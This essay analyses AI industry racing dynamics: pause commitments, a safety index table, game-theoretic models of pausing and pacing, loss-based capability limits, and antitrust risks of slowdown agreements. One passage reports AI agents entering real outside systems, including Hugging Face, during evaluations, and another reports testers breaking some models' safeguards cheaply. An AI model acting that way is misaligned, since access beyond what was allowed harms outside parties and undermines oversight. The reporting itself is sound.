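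Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, even if this meant pausing on its own. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to stop while its competitors went ahead. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also requires regular public reports on risk.

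Both changes make sense if an accident at one laboratory harms the others too. Suppose a safeguard costs a laboratory 3 in lost sales and prevents an accident that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost the laboratory 100. The safeguard saves 10 on average, so the laboratory keeps it. But if a rival without the safeguard would still cause the accident in eight out of ten cases where the laboratory's safeguard prevents it, the safeguard lowers the risk by only two percentage points. It then saves 2 on average, which is less than it costs.

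For a company that would lose another 400 from unthreatened businesses, the same two points are worth 10, so it should keep the safeguard. By this reasoning, Google and Meta should have kept their promises longer than the challengers did, but they did not. In February 2025, two months before OpenAI added its clause, Google described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work only if other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

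A company can weaken a promise and still act carefully. The most visible case of a company holding back a model in 2026 came after Anthropic dropped its commitment. Its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. As when it held back Claude in 2022, Anthropic had no profits from an older business to protect.

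OpenAI reacted to a threat much as Google had. Ramzanali and Thayer describe how Sam Altman declared a "code red" at the end of November 2025, after Google launched Gemini 3, and told staff to put aside work that did not improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. But by then OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users to lose, so its behaviour in 2022 is a more useful comparison. Even then, according to the New York Times, executives decided to release ChatGPT quickly, partly because they feared that a rival would launch a chatbot first.

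### How independent reviewers scored the companies

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* is the latest broad comparison of companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, tests of models and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

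The table shows the overall scores and grades in three of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Type of firm | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Challenger | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Challenger | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
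| Meta | Incumbent | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Challenger | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | Challenger | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Challenger | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Challenger | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Among the five American companies, the challengers have an average score of 1.86 and the incumbents 1.67. Across all nine companies, the incumbents average 1.40 and the challengers 1.21. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both challengers, is about ten times as large as either of these differences. Splitting the five American companies at random into groups of two and three would usually produce a larger gap than splitting them by legacy profit. In China, Alibaba and Z.ai have almost identical scores, although Alibaba has a huge online shopping business and Z.ai has nothing comparable.

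The scores have some obvious weaknesses. They partly measure how much a company publishes, and the institute can't check most of what companies report about themselves. It also campaigns on the subject it is grading, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The panel can reasonably judge published policies but has much less evidence of what happens when a manager wants to launch and a safety team objects. (The panel criticised Google DeepMind because it is unclear who there, apart from top executives, could stop a launch. It criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its safety advisers.)

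Tests of the models also do not separate the two groups. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Google's delayed flagship was not yet available, so testing an older model may have made Google look worse.

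Both groups also had accidents during testing in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems because a test meant to be a simulation was connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems. The number of cases a company reports is a poor measure of its care, because companies that test and disclose more report more incidents. But similar failures at four companies suggest that the causes were shared methods and weak isolation of tests, rather than profit from legacy businesses.

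### What could distort the comparison

The index grades only two American incumbents, leaving out Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers a broader group of twelve companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Their policies generally share the same parts, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and measures to stop outsiders from stealing a model. But companies with similar policies can follow them very differently.

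The companies' positions in the race may explain their safety scores better than profits from older businesses do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best models and the highest safety scores, while Meta and xAI, which have been trying to catch up, score lower. Falling behind could lead a company to cut back on safety. Investors and skilled researchers may also prefer companies that take safety seriously, which would help those companies stay ahead.

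Reputation can give either an incumbent or a start-up more reason to be careful. Google's managers thought an error would hurt them more than it would hurt a start-up, and the market's reaction to Bard seemed to confirm this. But Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so it could lose customers and staff after an accident even though it has no search engine to protect. Size also has mixed effects. Google can afford more testers than a small laboratory, but it also has more products to fit a model into and more managers who must agree.

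Regulation makes the 2026 releases especially hard to interpret. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users until it had added safeguards. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Google was also discussing safety standards with the government before it released Argon in stages. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report for each new frontier model they release, so the prompt report on Argon was partly a legal duty. The law cannot fully explain the earlier improvement with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about six weeks before the law took effect, though Google already knew it was coming.

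The companies' leaders also differ. Anthropic and xAI both began without an older business, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety, and Elon Musk runs xAI very differently. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can pursue superintelligence without worrying that other shareholders will remove him. With so few companies, one leader's views can outweigh any general effect of profit from an older business.

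Similar behaviour in the two groups also does not fully rule out legacy profit as a cause of haste. If Google speeds up to defend its search engine, OpenAI and Anthropic may speed up in response, and all three will look equally hurried even though the defence of search caused the haste. There is stronger evidence against the idea that firms hurry only when they have legacy profits to defend. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT before Google had launched a competing product, and Microsoft used its new Bing to attack Google's profits rather than to defend its own.

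## Who would gain from an agreement to slow down

An incumbent that races to protect an old business has a reason to want everyone to slow down. Its old business keeps earning money as long as no rival launches the new product. A challenger loses from the same delay because it earns little until it can take the incumbent's customers.

### Whose profits a pause protects

Suppose the incumbent that earns 100 a year from its old product is as likely as a challenger to develop the new one first. The incumbent would then earn 120 a year if it won and 40 if it lost, an average of 80. The challenger would earn 50 if it won and nothing if it lost, an average of 25. Suppose also that launching the new product has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that ruins both firms.

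Over ten years, ignoring interest, launching now is worth 640 to the incumbent and 200 to the challenger. If both agree to wait a year, the incumbent first collects another 100 from its old product, so its total rises to 676. The challenger loses one of its ten years, so its total falls to 180. The incumbent would therefore sign even if waiting made the product no safer. The challenger would sign only if a year of safety work cut the chance of disaster from 20% to about 11%, or if the incumbent paid it at least 20 to wait.

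The incumbent's advantage disappears if it also hopes to win a new market. If the winner would earn more than 90 a year from new customers, a year of racing would be worth more to the incumbent than a year of its old profit, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. Waiting would then cost the incumbent money unless the delay reduced the danger. Google Cloud's large backlog of contracts suggests that Alphabet hopes to win such a market.

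Challengers also have more income to protect than they once did. A challenger that earned 30 a year from its current model, and would lose that income to whoever launched the next one, would gain from waiting too. OpenAI is closer to this position than it was in 2022.

Executives at both Google, an incumbent, and companies that began as challengers have publicly supported slowing down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Three of these four executives run companies that began as challengers. More than 1,300 people also signed a letter, whose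 title describes them as employees of frontier AI companies, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. But a company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree.

### When firms need an enforceable agreement

Amodei added in January that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows when enforcement is necessary. It models two countries, but the same arithmetic applies to two firms.

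Each player chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both players' payoffs. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a player who accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first. The table gives the average payoffs for two levels of danger.

| Choices | Danger costs each player 10 | Danger costs each player 25 |
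|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that player, 34 for the other | 51 for that player, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When the danger lowers each player's payoff by 10, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to go slowly is worthless without a penalty for breaking it. When the danger lowers payoffs by 25, a player should accelerate only if it expects the other to, so the players need reassurance more than punishment. The dividing line is 16, which is the added chance of being first (0.2) multiplied by the difference between first and second place (80).

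A threat to an old business moves that line. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, an incumbent that keeps 90 of its old profit by winning and 50 by losing is 140 better off in first place than in second, so its dividing line is 28. For a challenger, or an incumbent whose old business is safe, it is 20. If the danger cost each of them 24, only the threatened incumbent would break the agreement. A company that would profit from a pause can therefore also be the one most tempted to cheat. (If a disaster would destroy the old business as well, the danger costs the incumbent more than it costs the challenger, which makes cheating less attractive.)

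Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which players earn income until AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round and a loss of 10 from the danger, the threatened incumbent would keep the normal pace if it earned at least 2 more per round that way than by accelerating alone. The replacement effect could provide that difference, because a firm that holds back its new product does not take sales from its old one.

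### How far two firms go before they stop

Firms might also stop without signing an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the hazard rate depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. Once both stop, the risk of disaster ends and each firm keeps earning from the technology it has built.

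A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the rate at which further progress would raise its profit. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises profit by 30% a year because the product improves, and by another 50% a year when the firms are level because customers leave the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40% a year.

The race can last at most about three and a half years, by which time the hazard reaches 0.8. At that point, a firm would rather stop than continue, even if its rival were making no progress. It can safely stop first because its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

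The lower limit is based on a hypothetical firm whose rival never got started. That firm already has most of the market, so it has fewer customers left to win and would stop after about 1.9 years. A firm with a serious rival has at least as much reason to continue, so at least one firm always continues for at least that long.

If the two firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop even sooner. Customers who switch between them add nothing to their joint profit, so only the 30% from better products counts, and the hazard exceeds that after about one year. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 22%, compared with 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper limit. With numbers like these, the firms in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate continue to the upper limit, so an agreement would be valuable even to firms that can watch each other perfectly.

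Neither firm in the model has an old business, but another of the paper's examples suggests how one would affect the decision to stop. In that example, progress lowers the cost of making a product, and firms in a larger market stop earlier. They already earn good margins, so each further improvement adds proportionally less to a profit that a disaster would wipe out. If the market is large enough, they do not start. A secure old business would have a similar effect. In the first example, a firm whose old business earned as much as its AI products would want to stop when the hazard reached 0.4, after about 1.7 years, while a challenger with no other business would want to continue.

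### Slow detection and distrust

All of this assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. In their example, the hazard rate is already very high, at 1 per year. If both firms stop at once, each gets the equivalent of ten years' current profit. If both race until the disaster comes, each gets about 1.2 years' worth. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the firm that stopped gets only 0.7 years' worth, because it loses customers and the danger continues.

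If the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the average delay would have to be under seven years for the firms to stop, because racing would be less dangerous and stopping would be worthwhile only with a quicker response.

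Distrust can be worse than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that will never stop, whatever happens, and that news takes two years on average. With the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is reasonable:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, two reasonable firms may both stop at once or both race for ever.
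- Above 17%, racing for ever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, the chance that two reasonable firms do so is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless in the example. With a smaller danger, firms would need more trust.

Faster detection does not always help when trust is low. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, shortening the average detection delay below 2.3 years removes the equilibrium in which both stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

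### Keeping pace with safety research

Most of the companies have proposed steps short of a complete stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and there is no danger as long as the leading model stays at or below a threshold that rises with safety research. Two firms are "pacing" when they are level and advance together as fast as that threshold rises.

Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard beyond the threshold. Suppose this hazard is constant, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pacing for ever, because both would earn more by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible. Above 1, racing for ever is not an equilibrium, because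 a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard equivalent to 0.9. When two firms are level, each gets 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, relative to its initial profit. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

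To add defence to the same formulas, suppose each firm has an old business that the other threatens, so that a rival's progress lowers profit at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1. The lower cutoff then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger because firms that take each other's old profits gain less by racing together. The upper cutoff stays at 1 because each firm still has just as much reason to race if it expects the other to.

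Pacing is harder because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an agreement for months before its rivals noticed. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other original numbers, pacing fails if the lag between development and release exceeds about 0.6 units of time. By then, a cheating firm could have built a model that raised its profit by about 84%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies to report on unreleased models.

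### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

An agreement to keep AI development from outpacing safety needs a way to measure how advanced a model is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that limits could depend partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options.

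The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematics problems, so perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would not go beyond a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

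On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under their proposal, a laboratory would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

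Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the main difficulty is that loss measures only the first stage of training. The second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not comparable with 0.76 at Anthropic.

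The design of a limit affects who gains from it. If every company slowed down by the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead. A fixed ceiling would instead let Meta or xAI catch up while OpenAI and Anthropic waited, so a leader that proposes a ceiling is offering to give up part of its lead.

Neither kind of limit would protect Google Search much. Chatbots can already answer many of the queries that Google earns money from, and a laboratory that could not train a better model might put more effort into shopping and advertising. Microsoft could gain more, because replacing office software may take agents more capable than today's. The argument that incumbents profit from a pause is therefore strongest where the threat to them depends on technology that does not exist yet.

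### The problem with competition law

A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to build better models would be an agreement among competitors to limit the quality of their products. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law has a similar ban, with an exception for agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

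Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that an engineering society could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition itself would lead to unsafe buildings. Laboratories would have a similar problem if they argued that competition in AI was too risky. They might do better to argue that a limit makes AI products safer and so gives customers something they want.

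Regulators have twice accused car makers of colluding to hold back cleaner technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department settled a case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission ruled that this was an illegal cartel even though the companies had not fixed prices. An agreement to slow AI development might reduce harm rather than prolong it, but it would also restrict technical development.

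In the example, the challenger accepts a payment of 20 to wait a year. Makers of patented drugs have struck very similar deals, paying rivals to postpone cheaper versions, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can break competition law. The two firms in the example together gain 16 from the delay even if it makes nobody safer, so their willingness to sign is no evidence that the delay is for safety.

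Each company is free to slow down by itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories would "individually" adopt common limits. But a court can infer an agreement from public signals followed by matching behaviour, and Altman and Brockman openly ask their rivals to agree. Sharing measurements could also cause legal trouble, because competitors can use them to coordinate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

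An agreement to slow down is legally safer for companies if the government is involved. American companies can legally join together to ask the government for a law that restricts them all, even if they would profit from it. The Defense Production Act also allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used such agreements to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

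### Telling a safety limit from a cartel

Even if a law removes the legal risk of an agreement to slow down, the economic risk can remain. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

The capacity example shows why a firm might welcome an expensive rule. The incumbent earned 2,025 a year alone and about 1,013 with a challenger in the market. The challenger earned about 506 before the cost of entry, so it enters if entry costs 350. If a rule makes every firm spend another 200 on safeguards, the challenger's costs rise to 550 and it stays out. The incumbent also pays the 200 but keeps 1,825, about 812 more than it would have without the rule.

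Companies can also capture how standards are set. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's widely used code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under competition law. Plastic conduit may have carried real fire risks, but the people who voted had a financial reason to judge those risks serious.

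OpenAI's leaders have recognised both dangers. Altman worried in August 2026 that a handful of companies could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes an earlier essay in which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever opposed applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". A high threshold would spare most new companies but still protect the leaders from any newcomer that got close to them, the kind of competitor they have most reason to fear.

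The table compares features that a regulator could check.

| Feature | Points to a safety limit | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training or release of models beyond a measured level of danger | Prices, customers or improvements to safe products |
| When it ends | When safeguards meet a published standard | When the members choose |
| Who checks | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | The members themselves |
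| Newcomers | Same rules as members, with help to meet them | Costs or votes that keep them out |
| Money | No payments between members | Payments to firms that hold back |

The OpenAI proposal ties its limits to safeguards and doesn't cover prices, but Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to check compliance. Kaplan's reply is stronger here because it raises the possibility of evaluators working inside laboratories. The evaluators could report to their own organisation or to a government, so rivals would learn whether a company had kept to the limit without seeing its technical plans.

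The test for defensive investment also applies to an agreement to slow down. A limit is defensive to the extent that a firm would not support it if its existing profits were safe from rivals. Outsiders can't observe that, but they can see whether a company slows down before its rivals agree to. A cartel member has no reason to slow down first, because it would lose sales and get nothing in return. OpenAI's pause in September would be evidence of real concern about safety if an outsider could confirm how long it lasted and what OpenAI gave up.
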